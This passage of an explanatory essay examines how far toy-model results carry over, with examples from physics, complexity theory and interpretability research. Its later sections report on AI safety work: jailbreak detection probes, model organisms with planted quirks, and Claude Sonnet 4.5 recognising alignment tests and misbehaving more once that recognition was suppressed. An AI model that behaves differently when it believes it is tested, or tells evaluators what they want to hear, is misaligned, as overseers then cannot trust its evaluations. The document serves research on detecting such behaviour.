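Jafferis, Zlokapa and colleagues (2023) replied in *Comment on "Comment on 'Traversable wormhole dynamics on a quantum processor'"* that only behaviour around the moment of teleportation, about time 2.8 in the model's units, matters. The signals return only by about time 10. The untrained particles do show size winding, but some show it later, at around time 4, which the team interpreted as lighter particles taking longer to cross. The team also tested the model with non-commutation restored. Adding a sixth term that does not commute with the others damped the returning signals and left the teleportation almost unchanged. In 1,000 random commuting models, only 29% matched the trained model's size winding on their best two particles,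 and 3% matched it on all their particles.

The restoration test is a good answer to the objection that the result depends on commuting terms, but a weaker answer to whether the result has anything to do with gravity, since the repaired model still has only seven particles. The 29% figure is also a problem for the team. If none of the random models has a gravitational counterpart, a signature that appears in 29% of them can raise the odds of gravity by a factor of at most 1/0.29, or about 3.4. The 3% figure looks stronger, but the team had selected its model for teleporting well at that very moment, so the model would probably beat most random ones with or without gravity.

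Five independent experts told Quanta Magazine that the criticism seriously challenged the gravitational interpretation. Later theoretical work is also more cautious about treating size winding as a signature of gravity. *Long-range wormhole teleportation* (2024) notes that single components of size winding need not imply a gravitational counterpart, and *Fidelity of Wormhole Teleportation in Finite-qubit Systems* (2024) finds that size winding of gravitational origin is hard to observe in small systems. *Quantum simulation of traversable-wormhole-inspired quantum teleportation* (2026) uses a chaotic sparse model instead and checks size winding for all eight particles.

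The linking argument for removing terms came from earlier work, which showed that the SYK model keeps its gravitational behaviour when the number of terms falls to a small multiple of the number of particles. But that argument applies to terms removed at random from large systems. The training searched for the smallest model that still gave the signal, much as the engineer with the vacuum formula searched for the cheapest object and ended up with foil.

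### What alignment theory lacks

Alignment theory has no equivalent of the renormalisation group. When Christiano and colleagues replace a neural network with a Bayes net, nobody can calculate whether the messiness they leave out is like a second-neighbour coupling, which does not change the exponent, or like a second dimension, which reverses the answer. That calculation would need a quantity to preserve, a class of systems that share it, and an operation that turns one system into the next and shows which differences shrink. Making a network larger is an obvious candidate for the operation, but nobody has shown that its effect on a property such as honesty follows a rule that researchers can apply repeatedly.

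Physicists also had measurements to explain before they had the theory. By around 1900, data on liquids already disagreed with the mean-field exponent, and decades of further work showed that very different materials shared the same measured exponent. Alignment researchers have not agreed on a quantity that they could measure in both a toy model and a dozen unrelated AI systems, and that would match across them if the toy model had kept the right details.

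## How computer scientists prove where a simplified result stops

Theoretical computer scientists, unlike physicists, can rarely check their conclusions against measurements, because no experiment can show that every possible program fails at a task. But the things they ultimately want to understand are often mathematical objects, like their toy problems, so they can sometimes prove how far a simplified result extends.

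### Circuits without negation

*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post by the theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, illustrates the P versus NP problem with the search for a clique of 300 Facebook users, meaning a group who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group is quick because it only requires looking up 44,850 pairs. But nobody knows how to find such a group significantly faster than by trying every set of 300. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps is at most some fixed power of the input's size. P versus NP asks whether a computer can always find solutions to a problem in polynomial time if it can check them in polynomial time. Most researchers think the answer is no.

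A circuit for the clique problem has one yes-or-no input for each pair of users and combines the inputs with AND, OR and NOT gates. Every polynomial-time algorithm has equivalent circuits with polynomially many gates. One way to prove that P and NP differ would therefore be to show that clique needs more than polynomially many gates.

The toy problem leaves out the NOT gates. Circuits with only AND and OR gates are called monotone, and they seem well suited to detecting cliques, since a new friendship can create a clique but never destroy one. A monotone circuit can detect a clique of ten among 100 users by ANDing together all the pairs in each group of ten, then ORing the results. There are about 1.7 × 10^13 such groups, so the question is whether a better-designed monotone circuit could be much smaller.

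In 1985 Alexander Razborov proved that circuits without NOT gates cannot solve the clique problem, which asks whether a network contains a group of a given size whose members are all connected to each other, at polynomial size. Later work made the bound exponential. According to *The Story of Sunflowers* (2025), a similar exponential bound for circuits with NOT gates would settle P versus NP, so the only remaining step seemed to be extending the proof to allow NOT gates.

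His method follows a small circuit gate by gate and keeps a list of conditions that approximates what the circuit has computed so far. Each condition has the form "these pairs are all friends". When the list grows too long, the method replaces a sunflower, which is a set of conditions that share a common core, with that core. This rarely changes the answer on random inputs from a suitable distribution. A small circuit would therefore give the same answer as a short list on nearly all of these inputs. But a separate argument shows that no short list does much better than guessing, so the small circuit cannot exist. A NOT gate breaks the method because the opposite of such a list is not a list of the same kind.

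Razborov also applied the method to a problem known to be easy. Suppose a firm has *n* workers and *n* jobs, and each worker can do some of the jobs. The problem is to decide whether there is a perfect matching, in which every worker gets a different job that he or she can do. It is monotone, since an extra skill never hurts, and programmers have had fast algorithms for it since at least the 1960s. Razborov proved that monotone circuits for matching need at least about *n*^(log *n*) gates, which is more than any polynomial. In 1988 Éva Tardos used a more complicated function to show that the gap between monotone and unrestricted circuits can be exponential. Cavalar, Göös and colleagues (2025), in *Monotone Circuit Complexity of Matching*, proved an exponential gap for matching itself, and another for the simpler problem of deciding whether every connected part of a network has an even number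 of members.

One fast method for matching relies on subtraction, and monotone circuits, which can only AND and OR, have nothing like it. The method uses a table with a row for each worker and a column for each job. Each entry is a random number if the worker can do the job and zero otherwise. With two workers, the table has entries *a*, *b* in the first row and *c*, *d* in the second, and its determinant is *ad* − *bc*. Each product stands for one way to assign the jobs. If at least one assignment is possible, the determinant is almost certainly not zero. With 20 workers, the determinant has 20!, or about 2.4 × 10^18, products, but elimination computes it in a few thousand steps by subtracting rows from one another.

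Clique and matching are both hard for monotone circuits, but only clique seems to be hard for ordinary circuits, which can also use NOT gates. So although Razborov's monotone lower bound for clique is correct, it gives almost no reason to believe that clique is hard for ordinary circuits.

### Natural proofs

Other researchers kept the NOT gates and limited circuits in different ways, for example to a fixed number of layers. They proved lower bounds for these circuits as well and hoped to relax the limits gradually. In 1994 Razborov and Steven Rudich explained why the methods in use would probably never reach unrestricted circuits. They noticed that the proofs relied on a property of functions with three features:

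- No function with small circuits has the property. To show that clique needs large circuits, it is then enough to show that clique has it.
- A substantial share of all functions have it.
- Given a function's complete table of outputs, a program can test for the property in time polynomial in the length of the table.

Razborov and Rudich called such proofs natural. Cryptography suggests a limit on what they can prove. A function of 20 yes-or-no inputs has a table of 2^20 entries, about a million. Cryptographers try to design small circuits with a secret key of, say, 400 bits, whose tables look like a million coin flips to anyone without the key. Trying all the keys would take 2^400 steps. But a test for a natural property might take only 2^40 steps, and it would distinguish the circuit's table from a random one, because random tables often have the property and the small circuit's table never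 does. A natural proof against unrestricted circuits would therefore provide a method for breaking ciphers.

The barrier depends on an assumption. The version in *Why are circuit lowerbounds so difficult?*, a draft textbook chapter, is that factoring an *n*-bit number takes 2^(*n*^ε) steps for some fixed ε above zero. No one had publicly refuted this as of late November 2026. Basu and Sabin (2026) reported in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* that AI had not publicly broken any widely used modern encryption. They also quoted the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson as "virtually certain" that AI companies were holding back major cryptographic results. A fast way to factor would remove this support for the barrier, though other ciphers might still provide some.

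Even if the assumption holds, the theorem limits a method and leaves open whether P equals NP. Richard Lipton, in his blog post *Who's Afraid of Natural Proofs?* (2009), wondered whether the obstacle was really an obstacle. An older barrier, from the 1970s, has the same form. Gasarch (2026) summarises the argument in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*. An oracle is a hypothetical device that gives any program immediate answers to a fixed set of questions. P equals NP with some oracles but not with others, so a proof that would work equally well with any oracle cannot settle the question. This rules out using diagonalisation on its own, a technique that constructs a problem on which every candidate program gives at least one wrong answer.

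Mathematicians can still get around a barrier by combining methods. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP that Leslie Valiant proposed in the late 1970s as an easier place to start. Circuits of polynomial size that add and multiply numbers can compute the determinant, but the proofs show that none can compute the permanent, which is the determinant with every minus sign changed to a plus (*ad* + *bc* instead of *ad* − *bc*). According to Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, both proofs first compress the circuit and then diagonalise, and the diagonalisation should be how they avoid the natural-proofs barrier.

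VP ≠ VNP is a result about a toy problem, and Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains where it stops applying. Algebraic circuits could be much weaker than ordinary ones. Deciding whether an ordinary circuit with two layers ever outputs "yes" is as hard as finding cliques. The algebraic counterpart, deciding whether a circuit computes anything other than zero, is easy to do by testing random inputs. For example, if the circuit's formula has degree 50 and isn't identically zero, picking each input at random from 5,000 values gives zero at most 1% of the time.

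The proof of VP ≠ VNP raised Aaronson's confidence that P ≠ NP from 95% to 96%, or from odds of 19:1 to 24:1. P versus NP remained open in early December. Aaronson felt a proof was not far off, while Fortnow did not expect to see one in his lifetime.

### The simplex method and its worst case

A linear program is the problem of finding the best value of a quantity, such as profit, subject to limits on things like labour and steel, each expressed as a linear inequality. The permitted solutions form a shape with flat sides. In ordinary cases, if there is a best solution, one of the shape's corners is optimal. The simplex method, which dates from the late 1940s, moves along the edges from corner to corner, improving the result with each step until no neighbouring corner is better. Bach and Huiberts (2025) observe in *Optimal Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method* that the number of steps in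 practice grows roughly in proportion to the size of the problem.

Theorists usually judge an algorithm by its worst case, and here the worst case is dreadful. Take a slightly squashed cube, given by

0 ≤ *x* ≤ 1, 0.1*x* ≤ *y* ≤ 1 − 0.1*x*, 0.1*y* ≤ *z* ≤ 1 − 0.1*y*,

and look for the largest *z*. The corner at the origin is one edge away from the best corner, where *z* = 1. But the eight corners have heights 0, 0.01, 0.09, 0.1, 0.9, 0.91, 0.99 and 1, and an edge joins each to the next. A method that always takes the smallest available improvement visits all eight.

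In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty built cubes of this kind on which the standard rule for choosing the next corner is also slow. With *n* variables the method takes 2^*n* − 1 steps, so for 50 variables a computer that made a million steps a second would need about 36 years. Theorists later found examples that take exponentially many steps for almost every major rule. In November 2026 OpenAI disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, as Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*. In some families of shapes defined by linear constraints, the shortest path between two corners grows faster than any polynomial in the number of sides and variables, so even a rule that always chose perfectly could need too many steps. (OpenAI also found an algorithm for linear programs whose number of arithmetic operations is polynomial in the number of variables and constraints,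 whatever the size of the numbers.) The simplex method is still as fast in practice as it was before these results.

The first alternative was to average over random linear programs. This produced good bounds in the 1970s and 1980s, but a random linear program lacks the recognisable structure of a real one, such as a model of an oil refinery's constraints.

Spielman and Teng (2001), in *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*, changed the toy problem itself. An adversary first chooses the worst linear program it can. Then chance adds a little noise to each number in the constraints. If *T* is the number of steps, *A* the adversary's table of numbers and *G* a table of random draws from a bell curve, the smoothed cost is

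*C*(σ) = the maximum over *A* of the average of *T*(*A* + σ*G*).

When σ is close to zero, this is the worst case, and when σ is large, the noise overwhelms *A* and leaves the average case. In between, the noise preserves the large-scale structure of the input but destroys its finest details. The long walk round a Klee-Minty cube depends on those details. In a 50-variable version of the squashed cube, the first step raises the height by only 10^−49, a difference that is lost if the constraints are off by one part in a million.

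Spielman and Teng proved that a version of the simplex method has a polynomial smoothed cost. The polynomial was enormous. For ten variables and twenty constraints it exceeds 10^166, although such a problem has at most 184,756 corners. Researchers have spent two decades reducing it, most recently Huiberts, Lee and Zhang in 2023 and then Bach and Huiberts. With *d* variables and *n* constraints, the main terms for small σ are:

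| Result | Number of steps | Increase if the noise is 100 times smaller |
|---|---|---|
| Spielman and Teng | σ^(−30) *d*^55 *n*^86 | 10^60 |
| Huiberts, Lee and Zhang | σ^(−3/2) *d*^(13/4) (log *n*)^(7/4) | 1,000 |
| Bach and Huiberts | σ^(−1/2) *d*^(11/4) (log *n*)^(7/4) | 10 |
| Lower limit for any simplex method | σ^(−1/2) *d*^(1/2) (ln(4/σ))^(−1/4) | nearly 10 |

The method in these proofs starts at a corner that is best for some other goal and gradually tilts that goal towards the real one. Earlier analyses fixed the starting goal in advance, and an unlucky choice could make the walk long. Bach and Huiberts pick it at random. Their lower limit on the walk's length comes from the shortest possible path between corners, so no other rule for choosing steps could improve the dependence on σ by more than logarithmic factors. However, the examples behind this limit are extreme, with about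 (4/σ)^*d* constraints, which is 64 million for three variables and σ = 0.01.

The smoothed problem still differs from practice. Most of the coefficients in real linear programs are zero, and the noise turns every zero into a small non-zero number. Commercial software also uses different rules from the one in the proofs. *Beyond Smoothed Analysis* (2025) tries to close part of this gap by modelling both the input data and how programmers implement the method.

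The same caution applies to hardness results in general. OpenAI proved the Unique Games Conjecture in October 2026, as Fortnow reported in *Open No More* (2026). The result implies that for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximation is as hard as finding cliques, but only on the worst inputs. Christiano's failure stories are also worst cases, and it would be worth checking how small a change to each story would prevent the failure.

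### Security proofs with an imaginary hash function

A hash function turns a message of any length into a short string, say of 256 bits, that looks random. Its code is public, so anyone can run it. It is hard to prove that a design relying on such a function is secure, so cryptographers often do the proof with a random oracle in place of the function. A random oracle is an imaginary box that answers each new message with 256 fresh coin flips and repeats that answer if the message comes up again. Anyone can send the box messages but not look inside it.

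The Fiat-Shamir transform, a technique from 1986, shows why it helps to model a hash function as a box that returns a random answer to each new input. In an interactive proof, a prover convinces a verifier by answering random challenges, and a liar can answer only a tiny fraction of them. Fiat and Shamir removed the interaction by having the prover compute each challenge as the hash of everything sent so far. Suppose a liar can answer one challenge in 2^128 and has time to consult the box 2^60 times. The chance of getting a challenge the liar can answer is at most 2^60/2^128 = 2^−68, which is negligible.

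In *The Random Oracle Methodology, Revisited* (1998), Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi constructed schemes that are secure with a random oracle but insecure with every real hash function. A simplified version adds an absurd rule to a secure method for signing messages. Before signing a message, the signer runs it as a program, with the message's own text as input, and compares the output with the hash of that text. If the two match, the signer publishes the secret key.

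With a random oracle, any program that an attacker submits has a 1 in 2^256 chance of matching, so the rule makes no difference. But when the scheme uses a real hash function, the attacker can submit the function's own code, which always matches. The security proof then fails because a real hash function, unlike a random oracle, has a description short enough to fit inside a message.

Defenders of the model answered that nobody would ever add such a rule. This was a fair reply for more than 25 years, because researchers had designed every known counterexample to fail. *On the (In)security of the Fiat-Shamir Paradigm, Revisited* also limited what defenders could hope to prove. Security proofs usually show that any successful attack would also break some simpler assumption. The paper shows that, for many well-studied protocols, no proof of this kind can justify Fiat-Shamir from any assumption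 for which we could check whether an attack had broken it. These protocols may still be secure, but proving it without the random oracle would take a different kind of argument.

*How to Prove False Statements* (Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov, 2025) then presented an attack on a standard protocol for proving that somebody ran a program correctly, so that others need not run it again. For any choice of hash function, the paper shows how to construct a program for which a cheating prover can produce a convincing proof of a false result. As in 1998, the attack works because a program can contain the hash function. But the strange part is now in the program whose output the prover certifies, and people had studied the protocol for years without intending to break it.

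Cryptographers disagree about how much this matters. *How to prove false statements part 2* (2025), from a series of blog posts about the attack, warns that ideal models can make people confident in schemes that are totally insecure in reality. *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, calls the new setting "slightly less weird (but still highly contrived)" and expects no practical attacks to follow, though it accepts that the result rules out a general proof of security. The risk depends largely on who chooses the program. A contrived program is little threat to a company that only proves the output of its own accounting software, but a service that accepts programs from strangers has to assume that someone will submit one.

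### Looking for the limit on purpose

Researchers can search for such limits, and the right search depends on what they want to claim. If they have shown that something is hard in a toy model, they can look for a task that is easy in reality and check whether it is also hard in the model. One such task, like matching, is enough to show that hardness in the model does not imply hardness outside it. In eliciting latent knowledge, someone could take a fact that people can already read reliably from a real network, restate it in the Bayes-net version, and see whether the published counterexamples still apply. If they do, the counterexamples are weak evidence of which methods will fail on real networks.

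After solving the toy problem, researchers can look for a solution that depends on something only the model contains. The signature scheme with the absurd rule depends on a box without code, and a more recent example depends on inputs with no size limit. In 3-SAT, the task is to set *n* yes-or-no variables so that every condition on a list holds, where each condition involves three of them. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was the conjecture that this takes at least 2^(*cn*) steps in the worst case, for some fixed *c* above zero. OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it in October 2026 with algorithms that are faster for large enough *n*.

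Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated how large an input must be before OpenAI's algorithm does anything other than try every possibility. Even the better version needs at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses, while the observable universe has roughly 2^266 atoms. Fortnow (2026), in *Another Step Towards Optiland*, predicts that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the solvers people already use. The refutation is still very important to theory, since many other results had assumed the hypothesis. But the algorithm makes no difference to what real computers can do. Nobody could have learned this from the theorem's statement, so Szeider had to work through the parameters in the proof.

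When a method has succeeded on several toy problems, researchers can look for its limits differently, by searching for two versions of the target problem that the method cannot distinguish but that have different answers. The oracle argument about P versus NP works this way, and so does the theorem by Friedl and colleagues, which pairs an honest AI with one that tells its evaluators what they would accept. Finding such a pair shows that a better method has to use something that differs between the two.

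Repeated failure to solve a problem is weaker evidence than such a proof. Gasarch asks whether a problem that AI had failed to solve for ten years could safely be considered beyond known techniques, and answers "probably not", because even then nobody would have tried every connection between different areas of mathematics.

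## Testing toy results on real neural networks

Researchers who study how neural networks work have an advantage over complexity theorists because they can run the systems they want to understand. If a result holds for a tiny network, they can look inside a language model to check whether it holds there too. Since 2022, one line of work in mechanistic interpretability has gone from a toy network with two hidden dimensions to a safety task on a model with nine billion parameters. The link between the toy network and the safety task turned out to be weaker than many people had hoped.

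### Five features in a plane

A network would be easy to explain if each of its neurons responded to one recognisable thing, such as a curve or a dog's snout. Some neurons in image models do this, but such neurons seem to be rare in language models, where many neurons respond to several unrelated things. To find out why, Elhage, Hume and colleagues built small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). Their hypothesis, superposition, is that a network stores more features (roughly, properties of the input) than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap.

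Their toy network takes a list *x* of *n* feature values, squeezes it into a shorter list *h* = *Wx* of *m* numbers, and tries to recover the original:

*x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*Wx* + *b*).

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, *b* holds an adjustable constant (a bias) for each feature, and each column of *W* is the direction of one feature. Training tries to minimise the loss

*L* = Σ*ₓ* Σ*ᵢ* *Iᵢ*(*xᵢ* − *x*′*ᵢ*)²,

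where *Iᵢ* is the importance of feature *i*. The data are artificial. Each feature is zero with probability *S*, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1.

With five features and two dimensions, what the network stores depends on the sparsity *S*. If the features are never zero, the network stores the two most important ones at right angles and ignores the rest. At a sparsity of 80% it stores four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% it stores all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon, 72 degrees apart.

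Suppose the five arrows have length 1 and only one feature is active, with a value of 1. Before the bias and ReLU, the network's reading for each feature is the cosine of the angle between that feature's arrow and the active feature's arrow.

| | Raw reading | With ReLU | With ReLU and a bias of −0.31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active feature | 1 | 1 | 0.69 |
| Its two neighbours | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0 |
| The other two | −0.81 | 0 | 0 |
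| Total squared error | 1.5 | 0.19 | 0.10 |

A network that stored two of five equally important features perfectly, and ignored the others, would miss the active feature three times out of five. Its average squared error would be 0.6. Without ReLU, the pentagon's error is 1.5, and shortening the arrows can only bring it down to 0.6, so sharing gains nothing. ReLU removes the negative readings and makes sharing worthwhile. A bias of −0.31 then removes the false readings on the neighbours but cuts the signal to 0.69. (For arrows of this length the best compromise is a bias of about −0.21, with an error of 0.06.)

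Sharing works badly when several features are active at once. If two features that are not neighbours both have the value 1, each reads only 0.19, while the absent feature between them reads 0.62. If all five are active, the arrows cancel and every feature reads zero. Such collisions are uncommon at 90% sparsity, where four out of five non-empty inputs contain just one active feature, but at 50% sparsity only about one in six do. Larger networks have much more room, because the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

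Elhage and colleagues thought the pentagons and similar shapes might be "too elegant to be true" and at least partly a quirk of their toy network. Another of their toy problems failed. To study neurons, they had added a ReLU to the middle of the network, but the trained networks bypassed it. When biases were allowed there, for instance, they all became positive, so the ReLU never did anything. They switched to computing absolute values, which needs the ReLU because |*x*| = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*). With 100 features and 40 neurons, each neuron handled a single feature when features were common and a mixture when they were rare.

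### Sparse autoencoders

Elhage and colleagues cared about superposition for safety reasons. They wanted a way to be confident that a model would never, for example, deliberately deceive people. If researchers could list every feature in a model, they would be much closer to showing that it contains no mechanism of a certain kind, including kinds nobody had thought to test for. A list of neurons could serve as the list of features if there were no superposition, but with superposition researchers have to find the directions that represent features.

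A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to find them. It describes each activation vector **x** of the first network as a sum of a few vectors **d***ⱼ* from a large dictionary, **x** ≈ Σ *zⱼ***d***ⱼ*, and in its basic form it learns the dictionary by minimising

‖**x** − Σ *zⱼ***d***ⱼ*‖² + λ Σ |*zⱼ*|.

The second term penalises using many dictionary entries at once. In the pentagon, most activations lie on one of five rays from the centre, so a dictionary of five arrows can reproduce each of them with a single entry. Dictionaries for real models are far bigger. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used 73,728 entries for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model whose activations have 2,304 dimensions.

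The early results were exciting. Korznikov and colleagues recount that autoencoders trained on small language models found entries that responded to DNA sequences or legal terms, and that other teams soon scaled the method up to Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4. One later project found entries that seemed to respond only to people and things the model could recall facts about. By adding or removing the corresponding directions, researchers could make the model invent an answer where it would normally have said "I don't know", or say "I don't know" where it would normally have answered.

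These successes make it easy to treat three separate claims as one: that language models store features in superposition, that autoencoders recover those features, and that the recovered features help with safety.

Superposition certainly occurs in toy networks and is plausible in language models, which store information about many people and subjects that come up less than once in a million words. However, neurons that respond to several things are weaker evidence of superposition than they seem. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that they can result from noise or a sparsity penalty during training as well as from a shortage of dimensions.

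It is hard to check whether autoencoders recover the true features of a language model, because nobody knows what those features are, so researchers also test them on toy data whose features are known. For the same reason, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) tests a newer method on the toy network of Elhage and colleagues. Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time, and trained four leading autoencoder designs on them. When all features were equally common, three designs explained about 67% of the variation in the data, which would normally be considered a decent score, but one of those three had found only 3 of the 3,200 features. The fourth design, TopK, found 99.9% of them, which shows that the features could be recovered from the data.

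When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, all four designs explained 71% of the variation. TopK found 43% of the features and the others only 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common. This is a problem for attempts to list every feature, since a mechanism for deceiving people might well be active very rarely.

Korznikov and colleagues then trained autoencoders on real models with some parts frozen at random values. These partly frozen versions scored about as well as normal ones: 0.87 against 0.90 for how easily their entries could be explained, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting concepts from a few entries, and 0.73 against 0.72 for making targeted changes to what the model does. One version was less random than this suggests, because its directions could move until their cosine with the starting direction fell to 0.8, which is enough to reach a cosine of 0.6 with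 any direction at right angles to the start. Still, the comparison shows that good scores on these tests are poor evidence that an autoencoder has found a model's own features.

### A safety task

An autoencoder might be useful even if it finds only some of the true features. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test of this on the chat model Gemma 2 9B. They compared using an autoencoder with using a linear probe to detect harmful requests, including ones wrapped in a jailbreak, which is text meant to trick the model into complying. A linear probe multiplies each number in the model's activations by a weight, adds up the results and flags the request if the total is high enough.

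The team trained on 4,046 prompts and held back 1,014 similar ones. Another 3,850 came from different sources and used jailbreaks absent from the training data. The data also included harmless prompts that look harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous instruction. Smith and colleagues expected the autoencoder to do better on the new prompts, because a classifier that relies on a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns.

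The opposite happened. The linear probe's probability of scoring a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one was 1.0 on both the training prompts and similar ones, and 0.999 on new ones. A classifier using a single autoencoder entry could not fit even the training data. With about twenty entries, it did nearly perfectly on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on new ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

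The team also trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations instead of the activations themselves. This lowered the probe's score by 0.002 on familiar prompts and 0.048 on new ones, so the information lost in reconstruction mattered mainly on new prompts.

This was a fair test of a prediction the team had made beforehand, but it is hard to say why the prediction failed. "Harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, even inside the model. Perhaps it is, but the autoencoder learned those concepts badly or missed some of them. Accidental patterns may also have had dictionary entries as clean as the real ones. Smith and colleagues admitted that, in hindsight, they were unsure whether even a perfect autoencoder should beat a linear probe here. The result is therefore evidence against the usefulness of current autoencoders for this kind of task,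 but much weaker evidence against superposition.

Autoencoders did help the team find flaws in its data. An early version contained questions only among the harmless prompts, and the team noticed because one of the most predictive entries seemed to respond to question marks. Cleaning up such patterns presumably improved the linear probe as well. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simpler methods could spot flaws in datasets about as well. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they describe how promising results for autoencoders kept disappearing once they had looked hard enough for a strong alternative. Google DeepMind's team decided to make autoencoder research a lower priority, though it kept autoencoders as a tool.

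### Simplified copies that match only on familiar data

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, had already studied simplifications that work until the data change. They used small networks that learn to match brackets. For example, a network has to learn that the next closing bracket after "( [ ] {" must be "}". The training sentences used 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep.

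In such a network, an attention mechanism locates the earlier opening bracket that is still unmatched. To study this mechanism, researchers often keep only the few directions in which its internal vectors vary most. Friedman and colleagues put the simplified vectors back into the network and ran it. With as few as four of the 32 dimensions kept, the simplified network made nearly the same predictions as the original on bracket patterns that had occurred in training. On new patterns, it often disagreed with the original, which was still almost perfectly accurate.

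In another simplification, Friedman and colleagues forced the mechanism to attend to exactly one earlier bracket rather than spread its attention. This copy matched the original except on brackets nested deeper than in training, where it did slightly better. Someone who studied only this copy would instead have overestimated how well the real network handles deeper nesting.

The gaps also appeared in larger networks that Friedman and colleagues trained on Java code and tested on other programming languages, especially for predictions that depend on using one particular piece of information precisely. A close match on ordinary data is therefore weak evidence that a simplified copy will predict how the model behaves in situations nobody has tested. It is better to also run the copy on unusual data and look for cases where it behaves differently from the model.

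### Models trained to misbehave

Interpretability researchers can also test their tools on a model whose behaviour they already know. They train an ordinary language model to have some odd or bad behaviour, then check whether their tools can discover it. They call the trained model a model organism. It is a toy problem in a real network, with the trained-in behaviour standing in for whatever an untrustworthy model might hide.

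The linking argument assumes that a planted behaviour looks much like one that arises naturally. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested whether a behaviour even looks the same when planted in different ways. They trained small models (about a billion parameters each) to have one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods for each quirk, and adjusted the training so that the resulting models showed the quirk about equally often. They then examined the resulting 61 models with four tools.

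How easily the tools exposed a quirk depended heavily on the training method, and no simple ranking of the methods held across quirks, tools and base models. But the quirk was often among the hardest to find when the team had worked it into the data for one of the model's original training stages instead of adding it afterwards. On average, it was also much harder to find in copies made by training a fresh model of a different type on the outputs of a model with the quirk. With one tool, an AI investigator identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in the original models and 16.3% in the copies.

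Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the usual training data have an unnatural style, which leaves a trace that the tools detect. A copy learns only from another model's ordinary-sounding answers, so it may not inherit the trace. If this is right, a tool can do well on model organisms by detecting how researchers made them. Mixing in unrelated training data, the obvious remedy, did not reliably help. In eight comparisons with that tool, it made the quirk harder to find twice, easier twice, and about as easy four times.

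Artificial training can also make a tool look worse than it is. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) re-examined 19 of these models. Two of the cake models showed their quirk equally often, about 71% of the time, but one was so damaged that it repeated itself in ordinary conversation. Across the 19, the logit lens, a tool that translates a model's internal activations directly into words, worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. There may have been less for it to translate in a damaged model. A correlation among 19 small models doesn't establish the cause, but it means researchers can't correct for the artificial training by assuming that real models are always harder to read.

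Wang and colleagues propose checking that a model organism has the planted behaviour, has kept the original model's abilities, and still writes and reasons like it. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing every tool on models made in several ways. Both precautions are worth the effort, because without them researchers could end up trusting a tool that only finds behaviours planted in one particular way. Neither shows that a planted quirk about submarines resembles a plan to deceive, and Szablewski and colleagues point out that their models are probably too small for anything that sophisticated.

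### Measurable tasks or full understanding

In December 2025, interpretability researchers at two leading AI companies published opposing views of what to do next. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued that completely explaining neural networks should no longer be the main goal. They had spent much of 2024 making autoencoders reconstruct activations more accurately, without knowing what a given level of accuracy would make possible. They learned far more from their tests on practical tasks.

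They now recommend choosing a "proxy task", something measurable on an existing model, where success would change one's mind about progress towards a safety goal. Their main example is Anthropic's 2025 model Claude Sonnet 4.5. It misbehaved in 0% of cases on the company's alignment tests, largely because it had become good at recognising tests. Researchers at Anthropic found a direction in its activations associated with being tested. When they subtracted that direction, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. The best direction came from comparing a single pair of prompts, and autoencoders did no better.

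Nanda and colleagues warn that a proxy task can also mislead. A lie detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now" would get a perfect score on a badly designed test but miss any model that lies more carefully. The researchers still allow work on toy networks and model organisms but hold it to a higher standard, because it is too easy to end up studying quirks that larger models lack.

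Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao compares testing a model from outside to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each experiment gives a little information, and the resulting picture may be badly wrong. A debugger shows directly what the program is doing. This matters most when two explanations predict the same behaviour, as with a model that may or may not be scheming. Gao also expects future systems to look very different from current ones, and argues that people who know why a method works are more likely to notice when it is about to stop working.

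Gao argues that this kind of research does get feedback. Researchers can, for instance, delete everything in a network except the parts that supposedly produce a behaviour, and see whether the behaviour survives. In 2022 a well-known explanation of one simple behaviour needed more than two dozen attention heads, with over 1,500 channels in total. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But the team does this by training new networks designed to be easy to understand, and Gao's hope that the technique will extend to existing models is still a guess. Even very small networks can be hard to explain. In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center published AlgZoo, a collection of "uninterpreted" networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters.

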